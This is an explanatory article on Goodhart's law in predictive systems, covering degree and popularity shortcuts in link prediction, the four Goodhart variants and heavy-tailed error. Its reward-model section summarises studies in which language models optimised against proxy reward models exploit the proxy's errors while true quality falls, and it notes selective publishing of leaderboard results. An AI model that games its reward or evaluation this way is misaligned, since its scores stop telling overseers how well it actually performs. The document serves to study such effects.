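# Goodhart's law in predictive systems: when node degree or popularity stands in for the intended quantity

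## What a proxy is, and why degree and popularity are used as one

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 about monetary policy, and people now apply it to schools, hospitals, research assessment and machine learning. In predictive systems, the measure is often how connected, popular or frequently mentioned something is. A system meant to predict which two people would get on, which drug acts on which protein or which paper deserves reading can often score well by favouring whatever already has many connections.

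### From monetary targets to a general law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many set a target for a monetary aggregate (one of several measures of the money in an economy). In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account on a central-banking blog, Goodhart recalls that each country chose the aggregate with the most stable past relationship to incomes, and hence to inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust could partly explain this, but Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates the banks had chosen.

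At a conference in Sydney that July, he turned this into a law that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, lists his *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first paper to mention the law. Goodhart calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, and he never expected anyone to use it seriously.

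The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. It is from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), where the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about audit in British universities and tightened a line that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. The idea may be older than Goodhart. In *Building less-flawed metrics*, Manheim (2023) gives priority to the social scientist Donald Campbell, whose own law holds that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it is meant to monitor.

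Campbell and Strathern were thinking of people, such as staff who learn what the auditors count and produce more of it. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures*, an article on recommender systems and EU law, explains the effect entirely as a change in human behaviour that invalidates the measurement. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, applied the same idea to prediction. In their model the training data are clean, but people later alter, at a known cost, the inputs the system uses to predict. A measure can also fail when nobody games it, because a learning algorithm that finds an easy correlate puts pressure on it merely by fitting the data.

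### Target, proxy and pressure

In machine learning, the target is the quantity that designers want a system to predict or increase. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the target because the two correlate. Strathern's "target", the number people aim at, is closer to what machine learning calls a proxy.

People usually choose a proxy because it is convenient. Manheim writes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important, and one of his examples is the h-index, which grades scientists by how often others cite their papers. The physicist J. E. Hirsch, who invented it, recommended it partly because anyone could look it up in a citation database within moments.

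A correlation between a proxy M and a target V is weak support for choosing whatever maximises M. Even if M and V rise together across ordinary cases, the course of action with the highest expected M may not have the highest expected V, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets out formally. The correlation describes all the cases, while maximising selects only the few with the highest M. Manheim illustrates this with basketball. Taller people play better on the whole, but among the very tallest, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest few.

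Optimisation pressure is how far towards the highest proxy scores a choice goes. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine a decision-maker who can see only the proxy, not the goal, and accepts every option whose proxy score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold raises the pressure. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) express pressure as the fraction of options kept. They keep those with the top proxy scores and examine what happens to the target among them as the fraction shrinks. An employer who rejects the bottom half of test-takers applies little pressure, while one who hires only the best scorer out of ten thousand applies a great deal.

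Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimisation, and they distinguish four variants by mechanism. The severity of the collapse is less settled than the popular wording of the law suggests. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises earlier work as agreeing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure increases. The gap can widen even while the target improves, if the proxy improves faster, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* cautions that stronger optimisation does not always lower performance on the target. The law is therefore a reason to check a proxy, but the amount of damage has to be measured.

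### Degree in a network of six people

In a drawing of a small friendship network, six dots represent Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Ema and Finn, and a line joins any two people who are friends. Ana is friends with Ben, Carla and Dev. Dev is also friends with Ema, and Ema with Finn, so the drawing has five lines.

The dots are nodes and the lines are edges. A node's degree is the number of edges it has, so Ana's degree is 3, Dev and Ema have 2 each, and Ben, Carla and Finn have 1 each. A hub is a node whose degree is far above the average. The average here is about 1.7, which makes Ana a modest hub. Degrees are far more uneven in large real networks, where a few nodes have enormous degree and a great many have hardly any edges.

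Link prediction is the task of telling which unobserved pairs in a network have, or will have, an edge between them. A friend-suggestion feature does this, and so does a program that proposes new uses for a drug. One of the crudest methods is the preferential attachment score, the product of the two nodes' degrees. Take two candidate friendships:

- Ana and Finn score 3 × 1 = 3.
- Ben and Carla score 1 × 1 = 1.

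Ana and Finn's score is three times Ben and Carla's. But most of us would think Ben and Carla the likelier pair, because they have a friend in common, while the only route from Ana to Finn runs through two other people. The score misses this because it uses only each person's number of friends, not how the two people are connected. If friendships among the six were reassigned at random, with each person keeping the same number of friends, the chance of any two being linked would be roughly proportional to the product of their numbers of friends, which is the score itself.

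Researchers commonly grade link predictors by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a method scores a random true case above a random false one, which is the meaning *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task* (Aiyappa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses in its analysis. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. The six people have five friendships and ten unlinked pairs, so there are fifty comparisons. The product of degrees scores the real friendship higher in 37 of them and ties in 8. Counting each tie as half gives 41 out of 50, an AUC of 0.82.

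That result is suspiciously good for a score that ignores who knows whom. It overstates the score's accuracy because each friendship was counted in the degrees used to predict it. A proper test hides some friendships before counting degrees, and with only five friendships in total, the result would be much worse. In a large network, the hubs still have high degree after a fraction of the edges is hidden, and Aiyappa and colleagues found that degree alone still does very well on the standard tests.

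### Why degree tracks so much and costs so little to learn

If Ana is more sociable than Finn, she will probably make her next friend sooner than he will. Her degree therefore helps predict how soon she will make a friend, but not which of the others she will befriend.

Or suppose that whoever drew the network interviewed Ana for an hour and only heard of Finn because Ema mentioned him. Ana's degree now reflects how much attention the interviewer gave her. Scientists call this study bias, where well-studied items have more recorded connections because more people looked for them. Degree will still predict which friendships get recorded, perhaps for years, since the next interviewer will probably start with Ana too. Checking predictions against newly recorded friendships does not expose the problem if interviewers are still focusing on the same people.

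The test itself also makes degree correlate with the right answer, and would do so even if everyone were equally sociable and equally well studied but had different numbers of friends by luck. To get true cases, an experimenter draws edges at random from the list. A node with ten edges appears in that list ten times, so, as Aiyappa and colleagues point out, it is ten times as likely to be drawn as a node with one. The five friendships among the six people have ten ends, and Ana is at three of them. Choosing a random end of a random friendship therefore gives Ana 30% of the time, while choosing a random person gives her 17% of the time. Experimenters usually get false cases by picking people at random and keeping the pairs with no edge. Hubs are therefore more common in the true cases than in the false ones, so degree separates the two regardless of what makes people friends.

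Popularity is also a count of a node's edges. If viewers and films are nodes and each viewing is an edge, the size of a film's audience is its degree. A paper's citation count is its degree in the network of papers. The number of times a text collection mentions a person is less closely related to degree, but it too mixes real importance with attention and with how the texts were collected.

Degree requires only one number per node, while a full account of who suits whom requires a judgement on every pair. For six people, that means six numbers rather than fifteen judgements, and for ten thousand nodes, ten thousand numbers rather than almost fifty million judgements. A method can exploit degree without capturing any other structure in the network. Maier and colleagues describe a general simplicity bias in deep learning, in which models tend to rely on easy correlated features, leaving more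 of their capacity free for other things. Such a feature is a shortcut when it produces a high test score without the ability that the test should measure. Their example is an image model that associates insects with foliage and fails when an insect sits on an unusual background. Degree can be a similar shortcut in a network.

### Where a predictive system optimises its proxies

The pressure on a proxy can come from training a model, choosing among finished models, or acting on the top items in a ranked list. These steps are separate, and different people often control them.

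Training needs an explicit mathematical objective, and Maier and colleagues stress that any such objective is already a proxy for what the developer wants. The finite training data add another approximation, because features that merely happen to go together in the sample look as useful as the ones that matter. An algorithm then adjusts the model step by step to improve its score. If relying on degree reduces the error, training will tend to make the model rely on it, even if nobody supplied degree as an input, because a model that sees the edges can recover degree from them.

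Testing many model variants on a benchmark and keeping the winner adds optimisation pressure, even where training added none. Singh and colleagues documented that some companies had privately tested many variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between two anonymous chatbot answers, and published only the best performer (recounted in Landgrebe and Smith, 2026, *Why machines will still not rule the world*). *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* ties optimisation pressure to how aggressively a system searches against its evaluator, so two teams using the same test can face quite different pressure. Selection also adds pressure across a whole research field. If a link-prediction benchmark rewards degree and each new method has to beat the last one on it, the methods that survive will tend to be those that use degree well.

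AUC averages over all comparisons, but a user sees only the top few entries of a ranked list. Among the six people, the product of degrees has an AUC of 0.82, yet its two highest-scoring new friendships both involve Ana, one with Ema (score 6) and one with Finn (score 3). Degree also determines the order of personal lists. Aiyappa and colleagues include a recommendation task in which a method ranks candidates for every node and keeps the top fifty. When the method is the product of degrees, Finn's own degree is the same whichever candidate he considers, so it cannot affect the order. Everyone therefore gets the same list sorted by degree, minus themselves and the friends they already have, so the suggestions are not tailored to anyone.

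Degree is still useful for prediction. If Ana is sociable, a predictor that ignored this would be less accurate, and most systems that rely on popularity do so because it carries real information. It is hard to tell when a useful correlate affects the output so strongly that the evidence about the particular pair, fact or paper makes little difference. A practical first check is a degree-only baseline, a predictor that receives only degrees. If it scores close to the full model, the full model's score is poor evidence that it has learned anything more. The baseline can also be used to check the test itself. In *Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity* (2026), the baseline's AUC drops from 0.77 to 0.51, close to chance, once the false pairs have degrees like those of the true ones.

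## Four ways a correlated proxy fails when it is optimised

A degree-only baseline can show how much of a model's score comes from degree, but not why degree diverges from the target, and the right response depends on the reason. Garrabrant's online essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separated four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. His 2018 paper with Manheim defined them more carefully and added subtypes. Several mechanisms can operate at once, and a response that suits one can make another worse.

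### Regressional: selecting the error along with the target

The regressional variant arises because any imperfect proxy is the target plus an error. Selecting for a high proxy value favours options with a high target value, but also options with a high error, so the selected options' target values are predictably lower than their proxy values. Manheim and Garrabrant call this variant the most fundamental of the four and impossible to avoid because it requires only an inexact proxy. If Ana's degree reflects her sociability plus some luck, choosing the person with the highest degree partly selects for luck.

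The simplest case has an exact solution. Let V be the target, N the error and U = V + N the proxy. V and N are independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with mean zero. E[V | U = u] is the average value of V among options whose proxy score is u.

Split V into a multiple of the proxy, kU, and a remainder, V − kU, and choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with U. That requires k = Cov(V, U) / Var(U). The covariance of V with V + N is just Var(V), because N is independent of V, and Var(U) is Var(V) + Var(N). Since V and N are independent normals, a remainder that is uncorrelated with U is also independent of it. Knowing the proxy score therefore reveals nothing about the remainder, whose average stays at zero, and only ku is left:

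E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(N))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same formula and shows that it holds approximately when the target is normal and the error is small and bounded.

If there are 1,000 candidates and the target and error each have a variance of 1, the proxy has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's proxy score is about 4.6. By the formula, the winner's target is half that, or about 2.3. Choosing directly on the target would give about 3.2.

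Choosing by the proxy is still far better than picking at random, which would give an average target value of 0. Increasing the selection pressure by choosing from a million candidates would raise the winner's proxy score to about 6.9 and its target value to about 3.4. The chosen option would be better than before, even though the gap between the two values would grow from 2.3 to 3.4.

For this variant, Garrabrant therefore advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy score, but expecting less from it than the score implies. Anyone who needs an accurate estimate can apply the formula or check the chosen option against a second proxy with independent errors, as machine-learning researchers do when they set aside test data. A proxy that correlates more tightly with the target also reduces the loss.

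### When the error is an item's popularity

Suppose a system scores items for a query, such as films for a user or drugs for a protein. The score is the sum of two independent parts: how well the item matches this query, and how popular the item is overall. The match is the target, so popularity acts as the error, and in this example its variance is four times that of the match.

By the formula, match makes up about a fifth of an extreme score and popularity the rest. If match has variance 1, the best of 1,000 items scores about 7.2, with 5.8 from popularity and 1.4 from match. Choosing on match alone would give a match of about 3.2.

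For a single query, popularity does no more damage than random noise of the same size. But noise would vary from one query to the next, whereas an item's popularity stays the same, so the same popular items keep filling the lists whatever the query. For two unrelated queries, the match scores are uncorrelated, but the total scores have a correlation of 0.8 because popularity accounts for four fifths of the variance and is the same for both. With 1,000 items, the two top-ten lists would share between three and four items on average, compared with 0.1 if random noise replaced popularity.

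Popularity is easier to remove than noise because it affects an item's score in the same way for every query. The designer can estimate this effect by averaging the item's score over many unrelated queries, which cancels out the matches to particular queries, and then subtract it.

In *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness*, Mateusz reclassifies the four variants as mistakes about a causal diagram. In his version of the regressional variant, an action raises the measure directly as well as through the target. Popularity fits this description because a system can raise its total score by showing popular items without finding better matches. He treats noise that only adds to the outcome as milder, because it leaves the best choice unchanged.

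### Whether the regressional variant is Goodhart's law at all

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's essay, argues that the regressional variant is too broad to count as Goodhart's law. Its example is that seven-foot basketball players are still better on average than 6′3″ players, so height remains a good measure at the top. It adds that even people who have never heard of Goodhart know they cannot perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure. The reply favours reserving the name for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect correlation.

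The reply concedes that the correlation between two quantities is usually weaker within the top of the range, though its author doubts that Garrabrant meant this. It also concedes that people may well underestimate how much even a high correlation weakens at the extremes, an effect known as "tails come apart", which could justify a narrower version of the category. Manheim answered in a comment that the 2018 paper and his later work accept or address the reply's points, and that the paper draws the connection to this effect more clearly.

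The example with equal variances gives some support to each side. The correlation between proxy and target is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.25 among the top 0.1% by proxy score. The statistical relationship has largely collapsed, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect. But the average target in that top group is 2.4, compared with 0 across all candidates, and selecting less strictly would not raise it.

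The objection is persuasive for pure noise but weaker for popularity. Someone who checked the score one query at a time would see a mediocre but useful ranking, and would have no reason to expect that everyone else was getting much the same list.

### Extremal, causal and adversarial failures

In the extremal variant, the relationship between proxy and target is different at extreme values. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″ (2.72 m), who needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. A model fitted to ordinary cases may be too simple, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves, and selection then reaches values where the curve matters. Or the process may change past some point, as when the wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can measure properly.

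Degree can fail like this too. A person with three hundred online contacts may well be more sociable than one with thirty, but an account with a million contacts probably belongs to a celebrity or a business and makes a poor friend suggestion.

To avoid this failure, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high proxy score, but not so high that it falls far outside the conditions in which the relationship was learned. This is the opposite of the advice for regressional error, which is to choose the option with the highest score. One method is quantilisation, which picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options. Another is regularisation, which penalises extreme or unusual solutions.

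The causal variant arises when someone acts to raise the proxy instead of selecting among existing options. For example, a person might notice that tall people are good at basketball and take it up to grow taller. In Manheim and Garrabrant's school example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills changes a shared cause of two test scores, after which one score probably predicts the other less well. If the teacher just changes the grades, the metric rises and nothing else is affected. In the friendship network, introducing Finn to fifty strangers would raise his degree without making him more sociable.

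Causal failures do not occur if one only chooses among existing options by their proxy values. When that is impossible, Garrabrant recommends checking that the proxy causes the target before acting on it. In 2017 he could not think of a good AI example of this failure. Recommender systems are a plausible one, since recommending an item can make it more popular.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goal, and Garrabrant considers it the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. It can work without any bribe or reward. If a regulator's metric is its goal plus an error, another party that knows this can promote options that serve its own goal and also have a high error. When the regulator later selects for a high metric, it picks many of those options and so serves the other party's goal.

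A proxy can also fail because people have an incentive to manipulate it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in colonial India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the reward. Similarly, when node degree is the proxy, a website owner can inflate it by building a link farm, a set of pages that exist only to link to the owner's site.

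The remedies for this variant are the weakest. Keeping the proxy secret may work against ordinary opponents. Garrabrant's only other idea is to choose a proxy so simple and optimise it so hard that adversaries have little control over the winning option. He says this is not a good plan, because very hard optimisation risks extremal failure.

### How the tails decide whether more optimisation helps

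With independent normal errors, stricter selection always raises the average target, but it may not when the errors have heavier tails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, which makes enormous values much more common than under a normal distribution. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is enormous, usually one of them is enormous and the other is ordinary. If the error has a much heavier tail than the target, an extreme proxy score therefore usually combines an extreme error with an ordinary target value.

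El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examined several cases in which the error is independent of the target. They kept smaller and smaller fractions of the options and tracked the target and its correlation with the proxy among those kept.

| Target | Error | What happens as the fraction kept shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | The average target keeps rising, while the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly |
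| Bounded | Exponential | The average target rises, then levels off |
| Bounded | Power law | The average target rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail than the target's | The correlation approaches 1 |
| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail than the target's | The correlation turns negative |

They call the law weak when over-optimising becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) added a benign form, in which, as Maier and colleagues summarise it, the target has a heavier tail than the error and optimisation stays useful.

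The labels are a little misleading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count the normal case as very weak because the correlation among survivors fades, but the average target keeps improving. In the bounded case with a power-law error, extreme selection is harmful only relative to stopping earlier, since it does no better or worse than a random pick. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors.

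The correlation turns negative because power-law errors that exceed a given level do so by an average amount proportional to that level. An option with a low target value needs a larger error to clear a high proxy threshold than an option with a high target value does, so when it clears the threshold, it tends to do so by more. The highest proxy scores therefore tend to belong to the worse options.

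For safe selection when errors are heavy-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and target. That is about half the options at a correlation of 0.9 and about 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, their limit is about one option in fifty billion.

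The heavy-tail rule is rough. In one of their own calculations, where the target and the error both followed power laws, following the rule would have meant stopping at about one option in 256, but the strong effect appeared only at about one in four million.

Degrees in many large networks roughly follow a power law, so a score that adds raw degree to a bounded, independent measure of match belongs in the third row of the table. As selection gets stricter, it picks out the largest hubs, whose match is no better than that of an item drawn at random. Taking the logarithm of degree turns the power law into an exponential distribution, which moves the score up to the second row, where the match levels off instead of falling. Kwa and colleagues warn that such transformations can backfire when the true target is heavy-tailed. Capping a trading program's rewards, for instance, would remove the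 incentive to avoid huge losses.

### When error and target are not independent

The formula for the regressional case and every row of the table assume that the error is independent of the target. Without independence, outcomes can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has its heaviest tail where the target is worst. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, yet stricter selection drives the average target towards minus infinity.

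A proxy can fail under optimisation even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues take a normal target with variance 1 and add a normal error with variance 4, but only for options whose target lies between −1 and 1. All other options are measured perfectly. Almost every extreme proxy score then comes from the options measured with error, so as selection tightens, the average target ends up no higher than 1. With an independent normal error, it would have grown without limit.

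Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the independence assumption. They find that dependence does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect when target and error both have light tails. This probably does not contradict Kwa and colleagues, who look at the average target, because this line of work classifies effects by the correlation among survivors. For a light-tailed target with a heavy-tailed error, Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with dependence in which over-optimisation occurs at a rate inversely proportional to how heavy the error's tail is.

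In a toy simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure used to choose the algorithm is the same as the true goal except that it underestimates this drift. Over 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting by the goal scored 56,539 on the goal, while the best setting by the measure scored 986. As El-Mhamdi and Hoang acknowledge, such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that optimising a measure can lose almost all of the achievable value even when its correlation with the goal is 0.8.

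Popularity and match are probably not fully independent either, since some items are popular because they suit many people. If so, a popular item is also a somewhat better match than average, and the 80% figure overstates how much of a high score is unrelated to match.

### Reward models: watching the target rise and fall

The best-known measurement of a Goodhart effect in machine learning is the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. They studied reward models, which predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions to train language models, so the reward model is a proxy for human preference.

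Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard because collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect would have cost too much. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

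They applied pressure in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. To express the amount of pressure, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the optimised model's answers from the original model's. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β as constants fitted to each proxy, the gold score followed these curves:

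- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and, if the formula holds that far, returns to zero gain at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

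One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which also scored well under the gold model. With n = 100, the top answer was a sentence about tornadoes. Its proxy score was almost four times the sponge's, but its gold score was negative. With n = 30,000, the top answer was a description of a pothole, which had a slightly higher gold score than the sponge. The smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many questions.

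Gao and colleagues used the four variants to interpret the curves. Regressional error alone would make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall, so they attributed the shortfall in α to regressional error and the eventual decline mainly to extremal error. As an example of extremal error, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped improving the answers. A causal failure would have looked much like a regressional one in their data, and they thought their models were too weak to behave adversarially.

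In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu, Park and colleagues (2024) later found the same shape of curve in methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgements as the standard, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve. So the decline does not depend on having a separate reward model.

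Kwa and colleagues questioned why the target fell, because the two open reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed scores, and an independent light-tailed error should not cause a fall. Their preferred explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, so answers that exploit a reward model's mistakes also tend to be bad. However, they could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails.

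The most recent follow-up, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), connects the peak to the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. In their theory, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Optimising beyond a KL divergence of about log M adds nothing and risks over-optimisation.

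The dependence on data is very weak, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The predicted curve fitted the experiments well, though for the smallest proxy a plain log M fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues liken the process to choosing among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons, which is close to the best-of-1,000 example above.

### Limiting the strength of optimisation

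If a target rises and then falls as its proxy is optimised, an obvious remedy is to stop near the peak. The online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* recommends limiting optimisation when an independent error is heavy-tailed, but not when it is light-tailed. The difficulty is knowing which case applies and where the peak is.

Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal and so the tail of the error is also unknown. They conclude that developers should stop early, with a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed, misspecified objective about outcomes will cause a catastrophe, but limiting its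 capabilities by the right amount avoids this and produces valuable outcomes.

Aouad and colleagues are more optimistic about finding the right amount of optimisation, since their theory ties the limit to the size of the dataset. But their rule only describes how the limit should grow with more data, so a developer still has to find where it lies. In their experiments, they located each peak using the gold score, which a developer working with real human preferences does not have.

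Developers often add a penalty on KL divergence to keep the optimised model close to the original. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar result, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit another.

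Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty may not protect the target at all when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very high scores are common enough that a model can produce them slightly more often while barely increasing its KL divergence from the original model. Its average proxy score can then rise without limit, even though it behaves almost exactly like the original model and is no more useful.

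Limiting optimisation helps even less when the error is popularity. In the example where popularity has four times the variance of match, popularity makes up about 80% of any above-average score, whether the score is moderately high or extreme. Selecting less strictly therefore lowers popularity and match quality in the same proportion. If popularity is heavy-tailed, weaker selection can keep out a few enormous hubs, but to get better matches from the same candidates, a designer has to remove popularity from the score or compare equally popular items.

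## Link-prediction benchmarks that degree alone can nearly solve

The standard link-prediction test compares hidden edges (the true pairs) with random unlinked pairs (the false pairs). The two groups differ greatly in popularity, so link prediction is a natural place to try comparing equally popular items instead. Aiyappa and colleagues (preprint 2024, published at ICML 2025) showed that a method using only node degrees can come close to the best scores on the standard test.

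### Why the ends of hidden edges are well connected

Sampling edges at random (the true pairs) tends to pick well-connected nodes, while sampling unlinked pairs at random (the false pairs) does not. If p(k) is the share of nodes with degree k, the degrees of nodes in false pairs roughly follow p(k), while those in true pairs follow k·p(k) divided by the average degree.

How well degree separates the two sets depends on how unequal the degrees are. The separation can be calculated exactly when degrees are log-normal, meaning that x = ln k follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The log-degrees of the ends of true pairs follow this distribution weighted by k = eˣ, which raises the mean to μ + σ² and leaves the variance unchanged.

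The logarithm of the preferential attachment score is the sum of the two log-degrees. If the two ends of a pair are independent, this sum has mean 2μ for false pairs and 2μ + 2σ² for true pairs, with variance 2σ² in both cases. The difference between the log-scores of a random true pair and a random false one has mean 2σ² and variance 4σ², hence a standard deviation of 2σ. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

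AUC = Φ(2σ² / 2σ) = Φ(σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below z.

| σ | Degree one standard deviation above the median, relative to the median | Average degree at the end of an edge, relative to the average node | AUC of the product of degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 0.84 |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 55 times | 0.98 |

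The derivation assumes that edges are as random as the degrees allow. Predicting links from degree alone can therefore reach an AUC of 0.84, or even 0.98, in a network with no other pattern. Degree does slightly worse in real tests, because hiding edges makes the remaining degrees noisy estimates of the original ones.

The AUC also depends on which edges are hidden. If the experimenter hides a small share of edges, picking each with a weight of (kᵢkⱼ)^γ, the same argument gives an AUC of Φ((1 + γ)σ). With σ = 1, degree scores 0.98 when γ is 1, 0.84 when γ is 0 (the usual test) and 0.5 when γ is −1. *Rethinking Sampling Strategy in Link Prediction* (2026) introduces a similar parameter, β, for splitting edges into training, validation and test sets. A positive β makes edges with a high product of degrees more likely to go into the training set, which leaves the test set with edges between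 less connected nodes.

### Twenty-six methods on ninety networks

*Link prediction in complex networks via fusing node centrality and local similarity*, by Zhang and Zhao, summarizes the published results of Aiyappa and colleagues, who compared 26 methods on 90 networks. The product of degrees ranked 13th, with an average AUC of 0.83, so half of the methods did worse than a formula that ignores who is connected to whom. By the log-normal formula, an AUC of 0.83 corresponds to a σ of about 0.95, which is only moderate inequality in degree, so the shortcut does not require enormous hubs.

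To correct the test, Aiyappa and colleagues kept the true pairs and changed the false ones. They list each node once for every edge it has, draw two nodes from the list, and keep the pair if no edge joins them. The nodes in false pairs then have nearly the same degree distribution as the nodes in true pairs.

Among the six friends, Ana would appear on the list three times, Dev and Ema twice each, and the others once. Ana and Ema would be drawn as a false pair six times as often as Ben and Carla. With these weights, the AUC of the product of degrees falls from 0.82 to 0.65. It stays above 0.5 because the procedure rejects pairs who are already friends, and in such a small group these include well-connected pairs such as Ana and Dev. Such rejections are rare in a large network with few edges per node.

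On the 90 networks, degree's average AUC fell to 0.54 and it came last, behind even the 13 methods it had beaten on the standard test. The margin above 0.5 probably comes from rejected pairs and from networks where hubs tend to connect to other hubs.

Aiyappa and colleagues also compared both versions of the test with their top-fifty recommendation task. The corrected test ranked the methods more like the recommendation task did. This makes sense because, in a personal list, Finn's real future friend has to outrank every popular person in the network. The corrected test often includes that comparison, but the standard test rarely does because random false pairs contain few hubs.

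The agreement is useful evidence, but the recommendation task is biased toward popular nodes. It also counts hidden edges as the right answers, and a disproportionate share of them connect to those nodes. A method that recommended hubs to everyone would therefore still get some credit.

### Training on degree-matched pairs

Developers also use link prediction to train models. A graph neural network computes a list of numbers for each node from its own features and its neighbours' features. Training adjusts the model until these lists separate true pairs from false ones. Other programs can then use the lists for tasks such as community detection, which looks for groups of nodes with many edges among themselves.

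What the model learns depends on the false pairs. With equal numbers of true and false pairs, the score that best separates them is the logarithm of how much more often a pair occurs among the true ones than among the false ones. Suppose that true pairs occur in proportion to kᵢkⱼsᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is how much likelier nodes i and j are to connect than their degrees imply. Up to a constant, the best score is then:

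- ln kᵢ + ln kⱼ + ln sᵢⱼ when the false pairs are random
- ln sᵢⱼ when the false pairs match the true ones in degree

A model trained on random false pairs has to encode degree to perform well, but it doesn't need to when the false pairs are matched to the true ones by degree.

For example, take a network with two equally large communities and log-normal degrees with σ = 1, and suppose that two nodes in the same community are four times as likely to connect as two equally well-connected nodes in different communities. Degree then accounts for about 80% of the variance in the best score for random false pairs. The AUCs are:

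| What the predictor uses | Random false pairs | Degree-matched false pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Degree only | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Communities only | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Both, weighted as random false pairs reward | 0.86 | 0.58 |

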